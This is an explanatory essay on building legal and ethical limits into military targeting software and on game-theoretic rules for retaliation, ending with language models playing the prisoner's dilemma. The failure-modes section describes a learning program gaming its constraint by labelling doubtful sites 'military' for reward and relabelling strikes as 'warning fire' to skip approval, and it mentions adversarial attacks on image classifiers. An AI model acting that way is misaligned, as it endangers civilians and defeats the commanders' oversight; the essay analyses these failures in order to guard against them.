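A program that compares losses assigns a value to every harm, including the death of a bystander, and a valuable enough target will outweigh that harm. Soldiers also work under rules that are supposed to hold regardless of the gain. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however useful such attacks might be. Rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when, where and how force may be used, can forbid even a lawful strike for political reasons. Since the 2000s, engineers have tried to write such rules into software as limits that no expected gain can override.

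### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a program gives each possible strike a value V for its military benefit and estimates H, the number of civilians it would probably kill. If the designer sets a penalty of k points per death, the strike's score is

V − kH

and the program recommends any strike that scores above zero. Let k be 50 and H be 2, so that the penalty is 100. The program rejects a strike on a truck worth 40 points and approves one on a missile launcher worth 500. The designer could raise k to 300, which would protect the civilians near the launcher, but the program would still approve a strike on a command post worth 1,000. For any finite penalty, some target is valuable enough to outweigh it.

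A constraint removes options before the scoring starts. The program then chooses the strike with the highest V from those whose H is at most a limit L. If L is 1, the truck, the launcher and the command post are all excluded, whatever their V.

A penalty can work like a ban if the designer knows the highest possible value of V and sets the penalty above it. If no target can score more than 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 for hitting a hospital rules out the strike, provided the program can identify hospitals with certainty. If it can't, it multiplies the penalty by the probability that the building is a hospital. A 10 percent probability reduces the penalty to about 100, and the program approves the strike on the launcher.

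No program can be certain that a building isn't a hospital, so an absolute ban on striking hospitals would block strikes on every building. The designer instead has to ban strikes when the probability that the building is a hospital exceeds a small threshold, such as 1 percent, and somebody has to choose that number. A constraint also ignores all harm below its limit. If the limit is one expected death, the program treats a strike that would probably kill nobody the same as one with 0.9 expected deaths. It makes sense to use both a limit, to remove the worst options, and a penalty, to rank the rest.

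Both methods are only as good as their estimates of H. If a program screens 1,000 strikes that would all exceed the limit, and badly underestimates the harm from 2 percent of them, it allows 20 of them.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his students produced the best-known early design. Communications of the ACM reports that he proposed the project in 2006 to the US Army Research Office, which supported it for three years. He called the central component an "ethical governor", after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. It sits between the software that selects a robot's actions and the motors and weapons that carry them out. Whenever the software selects an action that uses lethal force, the governor can alter or block it.

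The governor receives the proposed attack, a description of the target, such as "combatant", and how certain that description is. It can also draw on intelligence from a military network. It checks this information against two stores of rules. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule includes its source, whether it prohibits or requires force, whether it is active, and when it applies. For instance, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

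The governor then works through a fixed sequence:

1. It confirms that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and that there is a military need.
2. It compares the certainty about the target with a threshold that the operators set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot may manoeuvre for a better look.
3. It tests every active prohibition. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack.
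4. It tests the obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. At least one must apply, so the robot never fires merely because nothing forbids it.
5. It checks proportionality, starting with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition and keeps the one that does the least harm.

The last step also uses a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage according to the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the expected damage is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, or if any other step fails, the robot holds its fire and resumes its mission. The governor then reports which rule stopped the attack so that a planner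 or an operator can try something else.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulation of a robot aircraft that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where its orders allowed attacks. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the strike. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would leave both buildings undamaged but might kill the people in the taxi.

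In the simulation, which used invented figures, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. The aircraft also carried four Hellfire missiles, each with a 20 percent chance of success and a danger radius of 20 feet. If their chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 percent chance of success. But the governor tries a weaker weapon only when the harm from a stronger one is unacceptable, so it never compared the missiles with the bomb. The search order therefore built in the judgment that the bomb's higher chance of success was worth the risk to the taxi.

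The demonstration shows that software can apply stated rules when its facts are correct. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption, and they had not yet chosen methods for combining evidence. The table of acceptable damage was hypothetical. The governor removes strikes from the list of options but does little to find a less forceful response, so a commander who wants the robot to jam or warn instead has to make sure those actions are available. Communications of the ACM doubted whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

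### Smaller and more flexible designs

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that Arkin's design is too ambitious because a machine that must work out everything that is permissible, including what is proportionate, has many chances to make a fatal error. They propose a minimal alternative in which people choose the target and the weapon can only abort the attack. The weapon would carry a short, fixed list of things to avoid, such as the Red Cross symbol, protected sites and signs of surrender. A guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge could turn away if a passenger train arrived.

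An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz therefore propose that the weapon should hold back only for *unexpected* protected objects. If the people who chose the target already know about the symbol and have decided that it is false, the weapon goes ahead. This rule guards against mistakes, but it won't stop a commander who has decided to hit a real hospital.

Enemies might also fool the software with markings that people wouldn't notice. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered a stop sign so that an image classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team found that software that must first locate the sign in a scene still recognised it correctly. Galliott and Scholz think the question needs more research, and they would share the code and training images openly so that many people could test them.

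A great advantage of the minimal design is that its errors can only stop attacks that people have ordered. If the weapon wrongly detects a red cross on a warehouse, the result is a wasted bomb. An error that turns an interceptor away from an incoming missile is much more serious, so the abort function suits weapons for planned strikes better than weapons for close defence.

With language models, designers can write the rules in ordinary sentences. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, built a simulated checkpoint where a model directs drones and ground robots. When a command arrives, the software finds the three stored rules closest to it in wording and gives them to the model with the robots' current positions. The model drafts a plan, then, under different instructions, judges whether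 the plan follows the rules. One rule requires the system to default to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous.

The best of the four models tested succeeded on all ten commands. The worst failed every test involving unknown vehicles, simultaneous events or orders that conflicted with a rule. Ten successes in ten tries are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26 percent. The simulation also had no sensor noise and no enemy trying to deceive the model. The second check is less independent than it looks, because a model that misreads a rule while planning may misread it the same way while judging.

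Tests of legal knowledge give mixed results. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, questioned language models on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and reported critical gaps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The rate at which the models' recommendations complied with the law ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for a small model meant for portable hardware. Most violations seemed to happen because the model hadn't noticed that a rule applied. When the researchers compressed the small model to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 percent, so a military that tests the full version of a model learns little about the compressed version it deploys. Three of the nine models also graded the answers, and all nine date from early 2026 or before.

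A model that can reproduce a limit on force perfectly may still violate it. Like a confidence threshold, the limit should therefore be enforced in separate code that the model can't edit or bypass.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977 and reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) requires them, when in doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship, are not making an effective contribution to military action.

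The precautions in Article 57 require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

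These rules favour restraint toward civilians, but they were not written to prevent escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates the law on how to fight, which includes these rules, from the law on when states may use force. A strike on a rival's radar in an empty desert could satisfy every article above and still start a war. The presumption in Article 52(3) also doesn't clearly cover an unidentified drone over a base, because a drone isn't obviously an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes. A designer who wants to prevent escalation therefore has to put that aim into the rules of engagement.

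The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and its position on cases of doubt has changed. The Lieber Institute's article series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes that the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. The manual warned that such a presumption could encourage defenders to mix fighters with civilians. The 2023 revision, as quoted in the series, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

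That wording is hard to implement in software. One military lawyer objected in the Lieber Institute's articles that targeting almost always involves doubt, and that the manual does not say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The Department of Defense described the standard as a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time, which should let commanders act "at the speed of relevance". Commanders can try to make that assessment in good faith, but a program needs a numerical threshold for certainty.

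### Encoding one rule

Article 52(3) is a good candidate for encoding because it is short and names some of the objects it protects. A first attempt might read as follows:

*Block a strike on any object that the civilian register lists, unless at least two independent sources, both less than 48 hours old, put the chance of current military use above 95 percent.*

A computer can check every part of this rule, but the rule's numbers do not come from the treaty. The designer chose 95 percent to replace the word "doubt" and set a 48-hour limit because buildings change their use. The rule also protects only what is listed in the register. The treaty's examples of civilian objects are not a complete list, so the designer might reverse the default and treat every building as civilian until the evidence shows otherwise. That version is closer to the American presumption of 2023, and it would block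 more strikes on real military targets.

A program that enforces a rule should not rely solely on the data used to nominate the target. In the Minab strike, a program that checked the out-of-date targeting database would have identified the site as military and allowed the strike. It could have caught the error only by checking a separate, current record of schools.

Other legal duties translate into code fairly well. The duty to cancel an attack when the facts change means the software has to repeat its checks until the weapon can no longer turn away. The duty to choose the target least dangerous to civilians from several similar ones can become a tie-breaking rule. Suppose two bridges on the same supply route have military values of 100 and 95, and attacking the first would probably kill three civilians while attacking the second would probably kill none. A program that ignores civilian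 harm picks the first bridge, while one that treats values within 10 percent as tied and then compares civilian harm picks the second, though a lawyer could dispute the 10 percent threshold.

The table compares what a system could measure with what is left for someone to judge.

| Rule or concept | What a system could measure | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian object | Registers, maps, recent imagery | Mixed uses, such as troops sleeping in part of a school |
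| Doubt | Probability, age of evidence, number of sources | How much doubt should stop an attack |
| Feasible precautions | Time left, fuel, other sensors available | How much delay or danger to accept for a better look |
| Hostile intent | Speed, course, weapon radar, ignored warnings | What the other side means to do |
| Surrender | Raised hands, a white flag, an agreed beacon | Whether it is genuine, and who is included |
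| Proportionality | Expected deaths and damage | What the target is worth, and what is "excessive" |

Lawyers disagree even about entries that look technical. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the meaning of "feasible" is controversial in many cases, partly because it depends on the urgency of the attack. A designer can write a rule that infers hostile intent from speed and ignored warnings, but an innocent pilot may show the same signs and an attacker may hide them.

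People can disagree about whether a surrender is valid even when they can all see the gesture. In 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks later published, a lawyer told the crew that the men couldn't surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. A perfect detector of raised hands wouldn't have resolved the disagreement over what the gesture required of the crew.

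Proportionality is the hardest rule to encode because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* borrows an American doctrinal figure, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A fixed threshold is easy to program, but it isn't the legal test. One civilian death could be excessive for a parked truck, while several might not be for a launcher about to fire on a city. For *WARBENCH*, three military law experts turned the comparison into a checklist based on past cases. This makes grading consistent, although three other experts might have written a different checklist. Assaad and Dorsey say that designers rarely build proportionality safeguards into systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. Software can still block the clearest violations, such as a strike expected to kill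 50 civilians to destroy one truck, and refer other cases to a person.

### How encoded restraint fails

The simplest failure is missing data. Arkin's governor blocks an attack near a hospital only if its data include the hospital. If the map omits it, the prohibition doesn't apply, and an order to attack convoys overrides the default of holding fire. A rule can also fail by covering the wrong actions. For example, a ban on "lethal force" near a hospital would not stop a jammer from cutting off radio contact with its ambulances.

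Even when a set of rules is complete, the model may not receive every rule that applies to a decision. The checkpoint software that Solanki and colleagues built gives the model only three rules at a time, chosen mainly by similar wording. If a fourth rule applies but uses different words, the model plans without it. The software should give the model a short list of absolute prohibitions for every decision, regardless of their wording.

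Rewards can cause a less obvious failure when a learning program also supplies the labels that the constraint checks. Suppose the program earns a point for every target that reviewers approve, and the constraint allows only sites labelled "military". It has 300 clearly military sites and 700 doubtful ones. If it starts labelling 100 of the doubtful sites as military, it earns up to 100 more points without breaking any rule as written. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever scores well. People respond to such incentives too. American units in Vietnam, under pressure to report high body counts, sometimes recorded dead civilians as enemy fighters.

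Actions can be relabeled in the same way. If a "strike" needs a general's approval and "warning fire" does not, the system may recommend more warning fire that lands very close. The best protection is to have a separate team train and score the classifier on accuracy alone, and to define the constraint by an action's likely physical effects rather than its name.

Rules can also contradict each other. A prohibition on firing near a hospital conflicts with an order to protect the hospital from an approaching drone. Arkin's governor always puts prohibitions first, which is clear and usually right, but here it would let the drone through. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into autonomous systems, points out that military systems may have to act alongside those of allies. If their rules of engagement differ, one country's software could pass a target to an ally's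 software that has no rule against attacking that target.

Weak measures of success can hide conflicts between orders and rules. Solanki and colleagues told models to send every robot to the east gate, although a rule required at least one at each gate. Some models obeyed the order and left the other gates uncovered. The strict measure counted this as a failure, but the looser one, which considered the overall aim, could count it as a success. An official who saw only the looser score might believe that the rules were working.

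Commanders can loosen a limit without changing a law-of-war rule. In Arkin's design, changing such a rule takes two keys, but the importance of a target is a separate setting. Raising it from level 2 to level 3 makes medium collateral damage permissible. After a deadly attack on their troops, commanders may have good reasons to accept more risk to others, and they may also be angry. Software can require a second person to approve each change, record the reason and restore the old setting after a day or two, but it can't make a government choose a strict setting in the first place. As Assaad and Dorsey observe, Israel's targeting systems could in principle pass a formal legal review and still contribute to unlawful harm through the speed and scale of their use.

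### Fixed rules and judgment in combat

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that military doctrine should settle these trade-offs before combat, because frightened and tired people will settle them differently each time. In his example, soldiers in a war zone see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They could attack a family or let a bomb through, and reducing the chance of one mistake raises the chance of the other.

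He answers the objection that combat is too varied for fixed rules by arguing that if soldiers can learn from the van's route and timing, a model can use the same cues. He adds that a person with a few seconds to decide may also fail in a situation so new that the model fails. He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, instead of approving each shot.

Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator knows nothing that the machine doesn't, but a soldier may know, for example, that there is a wedding in the village that day. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983, doubted the system itself, and a rule inside the system could not have provided that check. However, a rule requiring working identification equipment might have stopped the crew of the *Gettysburg* from firing at friendly jets in 2024.

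Fixed rules also change how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 patrols each meet a white van with a family inside. If each crew has an independent 5 percent chance of firing, about five vans are hit. If every patrol relies on one program that has a 5 percent chance of containing a faulty rule, the average is the same, but either no vans are hit or all 100 are. Operators who watch for patterns would notice the fault only after several attacks. In a crisis, a rival might excuse five mistakes spread over months, but it would probably see 100 in one morning as policy. Engineers can, however, correct every copy of the software at once if they find the fault in time.

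The best arrangement probably makes it easier for people to add restraint than to remove it. Any operator could stop an attack that the rules allow, but launching one that the rules prohibit would require a second approval. This keeps the consistency that Santoro wants and still lets the soldier who knows about the wedding intervene. It will sometimes block a necessary shot, which is a serious drawback for a ship under missile attack but a small one for a planned strike on a warehouse.

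### Machines that can accept being shot at

People who think they are about to die often shoot first, and the law and their orders usually permit this within limits. A machine has no life to protect, so Arkin argued that robots need not claim self-defence and should put civilian lives above their own survival. He admitted that nothing guarantees militaries will build them this way.

The drone example from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose a ship's crew has no jammer and must either fire at an unidentified drone or wait. Under the losses used there, waiting has a loss of 100 if the drone is hostile, so the crew should fire when the probability p that it is hostile is above 0.68. If the ship is instead an uncrewed patrol boat whose destruction counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 10p for waiting and still 200 − 195p for firing. Firing is then better only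 when p is above 200/205, or about 0.98. If losing the boat counts for less than 5, firing is never better.

An uncrewed boat can take risks that no commander would ask of a crew. It can move closer to read a hull number, keep broadcasting a warning while a gun is aimed at it, or wait until the other side has fired. Each of these actions replaces a guess about intent with an observation. The "feasible" precautions required by Article 57 may also become more demanding, since danger to the attacker's own troops is no longer a reason to skip a closer look.

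The argument against letting uncrewed machines shoot back in self-defense is weaker when the machine protects people. An uncrewed interceptor guarding a barracks has to treat an incoming missile as a threat to the people inside as well as to itself. The argument is also weaker for expensive machines, since few governments would treat the loss of a $130 million surveillance drone as trivial. A rival that knows the machines won't shoot back may destroy or capture them freely, a risk also suggested by one of Lin-Greenberg's wargames. The owner can still respond later, after people have studied what happened.

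Designers have to decide explicitly whether an uncrewed boat may fire to protect itself. Rules of engagement for crewed ships normally include a right of self-defence. If engineers copy those rules into an uncrewed boat, it will fire even when only the boat is at risk, unless someone limits that right to attacks that endanger people.

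## Rules for answering an adversary without a spiral of retaliation

If Blue's uncrewed patrol boat holds its fire against Red's gunboats, that settles only one encounter. If the gunboats may come back next week, Blue needs a policy for the whole series of encounters, because its response today affects what Red tries next. Blue may lose all its boats if it never shoots back, but always doing so may lead to a feud that neither side wanted.

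Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (leave the other side alone) or defect (do something hostile). Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. States in a security dilemma face much the same problem.

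Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to enter computer programs in a tournament of this game. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Axelrod thought it did well because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side cooperates and is easy to predict. But in the closest re-run of his tournament, about twenty years after his book, tit for tat came fourteenth out of 50. A rule's score depends on which other rules it plays against, and no rule is best against all others.

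Tit for tat also deters only players who expect to meet again. Suppose Blue plays tit for tat, and Red defects once and then returns to cooperation. Red gains 2 points immediately, because it scores 5 instead of 3, and loses 3 points in the next round, when Blue retaliates and Red scores 0. Defecting therefore lowers Red's expected score only if the chance of a next round is above two in three.

### What one mistake does

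Tit for tat works badly between armed forces because they misread each other. Suppose Blue's radar crew mistakes a Red weather flight for a hostile probe, and Blue retaliates in the next round. As far as Red knows, it has done nothing wrong, so it retaliates in turn. By then Blue has gone back to cooperating and takes Red's reply as a fresh attack. The two sides keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake either ends the cycle or makes both defect at once.

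Even rare mistakes do severe damage over a long run. In tit for tat, each side copies the other's last move, so Blue's move in round 100 traces back through 99 copies to somebody's first move. If that first move was cooperative, Blue's move is hostile only when an odd number of the copies were misread. With a 1 percent chance of error per copy, the chance of cooperation is about 92 percent in round 10 and 57 percent in round 100, and it keeps falling toward 50 percent. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, derives the same limit from a table of the four possible outcomes of a round, each of which eventually occurs a quarter of the time. The average score is then 2.25, the same as if both sides had tossed coins. Better sensors delay this decline but don't prevent it. Geritz also shows that short games with rare errors stay mostly cooperative, so the problem is worse for a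 rivalry of many years than for a crisis of ten moves.

In Schelling's model of mutual alarm, fear subsides only if the two sides' reaction rates multiply to less than one. When both sides play tit for tat, each hostile act produces another, so both rates are exactly one and the effects of a mistake never fade.

### Forgiveness and contrition

In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that some unconditional generosity repairs tit for tat without exposing a player to exploitation. The resulting rule, generous tit for tat, always cooperates after the other side cooperates and forgives a random fraction *g* of its defections.

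The safe size of *g* follows from what a rival could gain. If Red defects once and then cooperates, it still gains 2 points, but Blue now retaliates only with probability 1 − g, so Red's expected loss is 3(1 − g). The defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, which means that *g* can be at most 1/3. Red could also defect in every round, scoring 5 when Blue forgives and 1 when it doesn't, or 1 + 4g on average. That is no better than the 3 points from peace as long as *g* is at most 1/2. Blue has to respect both limits, so it can forgive one defection in three. With *T* for the score from defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone, the general rule is

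g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints this formula but gives the answer for these payoffs as 25 percent, apparently an arithmetic slip.

The limit of one in three applies only if the game will almost certainly continue. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the punishment may never come, and the limit falls to about one in four. At 25 percent, it falls to one in nine. A government that expects a showdown soon has less room to forgive than one that expects to share a border for decades.

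Forgiving a third of defections lowers the reaction rate from 1 to 2/3. A single mistaken attack then leads to three hostile acts on average, including the mistake, before the exchange ends. With a 1 percent chance of misreading each move, two players who forgive at this rate cooperate about 98 percent of the time in the long run, compared with 50 percent for two tit-for-tat players.

Contrite tit for tat fixes the problem differently, by keeping track of who is in the wrong. A player that defects without cause loses its good standing, accepts one retaliation without answering it, and regains its standing by cooperating. Retaliation against a player in bad standing doesn't count as a new offence.

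The table shows ten rounds. Blue's jammer switches on by accident in round 3. "C" stands for cooperate and "D" for defect. Under the "grim trigger" rule, a player defects in every round after the other side's first defection.

| Rule that both sides follow | Blue's moves | Red's moves | Blue's score | Red's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these, with no accident | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 30 |
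| Tit for tat | CCDCDCDCDC | CCCDCDCDCD | 26 | 26 |
| Generous, and Red happens to forgive at once | CCDCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCCCC | 32 | 27 |
| Contrite | CCDCCCCCCC | CCCDCCCCCC | 29 | 29 |
| Grim trigger | CCDCDDDDDD | CCCDDDDDDD | 17 | 17 |

Contrition does well here because Blue knows its jammer misfired. It would have failed if Blue had jammed Red after misreading a Red flight in round 2. Blue would then have considered the jamming a fair reply and Red's answer a new offence, and the moves would have been the same as under tit for tat. A military that wants to use contrition therefore needs logs good enough to show its commanders that the mistake was theirs, and commanders willing to believe the logs.

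Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these repairs in games where players sometimes fail to carry out the move they chose. Generosity worked well against opponents that had not adapted to errors. Contrition worked better against those that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving an opening to exploit. A third rule, Pavlov, which repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 and switches if it scored 0 or 1, was less robust. Against a rival that always attacks, Pavlov tries cooperating again every second round, so the rival averages 3 points, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, and has no reason to stop attacking.

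Dal Bó and Pujals (2012) proved in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that, in infinitely repeated games, unforgiving rules do worst when both sides are patient and mistakes are rare. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) likewise favours limited retaliation over grim trigger when players make occasional mistakes. But the case for forgiveness depends on players usually reading each other's moves correctly. As the error rate approaches one half, the other side's apparent moves carry almost no information, and a player does best by defecting every time. A military that can barely tell attacks from accidents should therefore spend money on telling them apart before it debates how much to forgive.

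### Starting from hostility

Two tit-for-tat players that begin by defecting will keep defecting, since each copies the other's last move. To end the cycle, one of them has to cooperate first, unprompted. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

Under GRIT, Blue announces a small concession in advance and carries it out on schedule, without waiting for Red to agree. Without the announcement, Red might mistake a quiet week for a lull before an attack. Blue also invites Red to respond with a step of its own choosing. If Red does nothing, Blue continues with further small steps for a while. According to Russia Matters, this persistence is what most justifies the acronym. If Red reciprocates, Blue takes a somewhat larger step. If Red does something warlike, Blue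 responds firmly enough to show that it isn't weak, but not so strongly that it ends the process.

The steps are small so that Blue loses little if the adversary does not match them. Suppose Blue would lose 1 point on each of three unmatched concessions and gain 20 from a successful exchange. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 3/23, or about 13 percent.

The usual historical example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet Union responded, and by August the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The Belfer Center credits the approach with reciprocal cuts in military budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and front-line troops in Central Europe. It also notes that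 Washington could have reversed its steps without major harm to its security.

Critics see that last feature as a sign that the steps achieved little. Neither side gave up any future option, and both kept testing underground. The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and this treaty the outstanding example. The exchange of concessions had also stalled by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode as "the Kennedy experiment", blamed inflated expectations, objections from allies (above all West Germany), and the approaching American election. GRIT may have produced the first steps without being able to sustain them.

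GRIT may not have produced the first steps, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months earlier and they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. An earlier exchange of restraint, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all paused testing in 1958, broke down in September 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of explosions.

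The second common example is from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw American short-range nuclear weapons from bases and ships around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both men wanted those weapons under firm control, so this was an easy test of reciprocity. These cases show that a rival will sometimes match a concession made without a treaty, but not how often, since nobody has a full list of the concessions that rivals ignored.

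### Can a rival exploit forgiveness?

A rival that knows the rule can plan around it. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It did better than tit for tat in a tournament where every move had a 10 percent chance of changing by accident. But a rival that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round, while the forgiving side averages 1.5. At sea, Red could ram a patrol boat every second week indefinitely without triggering a response.

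*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out that generous tit for tat avoids this trap by forgiving at random. Against a player that forgives one defection in three, the same rival scores 5 in the rounds when it defects and an average of 1 in the rounds when it cooperates. Overall it averages 3, the same as it would get from peace, and it would average less than that if Blue forgave slightly less often.

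A defence ministry would probably refuse to let a random number decide whether it answers an attack. It could instead overlook a fixed number of minor incidents, say one a month. Red could plan around a fixed limit too, but it would know that only one minor incident a month would go unanswered. Omega tit for tat, one of the two top scorers in the re-run of Axelrod's tournament, uses a more flexible limit. It counts how long the players have been taking turns to retaliate, and cooperates to break the cycle when that count gets too high. It separately counts erratic or persistently hostile behaviour, and stops cooperating altogether when that count gets too high.

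Red may also disguise attacks as accidents. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that generous players settle back into cooperation after errors, but notes that a departure from cooperation may be a ploy. Over many moves, Blue can detect this by counting Red's claimed accidents. If honest accidents happen in 1 percent of moves, the chance of five or more in 100 moves is only about 0.3 percent, so a Red that claims five is almost certainly lying or has a serious equipment problem. Blue can't use this test in a crisis of only six moves, because that is too few to show a pattern.

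Blue can also make its reply smaller than the offence, as Osgood advised. The side receiving a reply may see it as about equal even when the side giving it thinks it a little too soft. Suppose each side judges the harm it suffers to be 20 percent worse than the harm it inflicts. If both reply with what they regard as equal force, each reply is 20 percent stronger than the last, and the tenth is about six times as strong as the original attack. If both aim at 80 percent of what they think they suffered, each reply is 4 percent weaker than the last, and the exchange slowly fades.

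Harsh replies don't reliably deter an adversary. In two experiments reported in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior*, Benard found that aggression deterred people when it was expensive for them to build up their capacity to hurt the other side, but failed to deter aggressive partners when it was cheap. On this evidence, a show of force may work less well against a rival that relies on drones and cyber tools, which are cheaper than bombers.

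Some evidence also suggests that people respond to generosity by cooperating more. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* reports on 60 people who unknowingly played against one of two kinds of program. Extortionate programs took the larger share of any joint gain, while generous programs left it to the human. People cooperated 34.2 percent of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7 percent of the time with generous ones. Their cooperation with generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. The generous programs also earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

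That result may not hold for rivals who care about being ahead. A later experiment found that extortionate players were harder to discipline when being more competitive earned them extra gain (*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*). Governments often value a lead over their rivals for its own sake, so their situation is closer to the second experiment than to the first.

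None of these replies works if Blue can't retaliate, and a laboratory study of Osgood's proposal suggests why. People whose earlier attacks had met equal retaliation were at first more cooperative when their opponent began making honest promises to cooperate. The effect wore off, presumably because the opponent no longer punished them for exploiting those promises. The same problem appeared in the first-strike model, where attacking Blue became more attractive if Blue held back even after a confirmed attack.

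Blue can also make peace worth more to Red. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, finds that the most forgiving rules perform best under noise but are easier to exploit, and that a larger reward for cooperation makes them more stable. If mutual cooperation is worth 4 points instead of 3, the formula lets Blue forgive three defections in four. Trade or a fishing-rights agreement could therefore do more to make restraint safe than any refinement of the retaliation rule.

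### Language models in the same game

Language models can also play this game, and their play differs from model to model. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last one, Anthropic played against fixed rules such as tit for tat. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. Every tournament had five phases, and after each phase the high-scoring players gained copies while the low-scoring ones lost them. The researchers told the models the payoffs and the chance (10, 25 or 75 percent) that a match would end after any round.

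Cooperative models did well when matches were likely to be long. When a match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88 percent of its moves and grew from two copies to three, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, Gemini's cooperation dropped to 2.2 percent and it took 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose to 95.7 percent, and it had no copies left by the third phase.

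The setting explains much of that collapse. A match with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round lasts 1.33 rounds on average, and the 25 percent chance of another round is far below the two in three that tit for tat needs to deter defection. Tit for tat died out in the same phase. GPT-4o mini erred by continuing to cooperate when the threat of punishment was too weak to deter defection. In one sampled explanation, it cited the 75 percent figure but still cooperated to "foster trust". Gemini miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds and cooperated on that basis.

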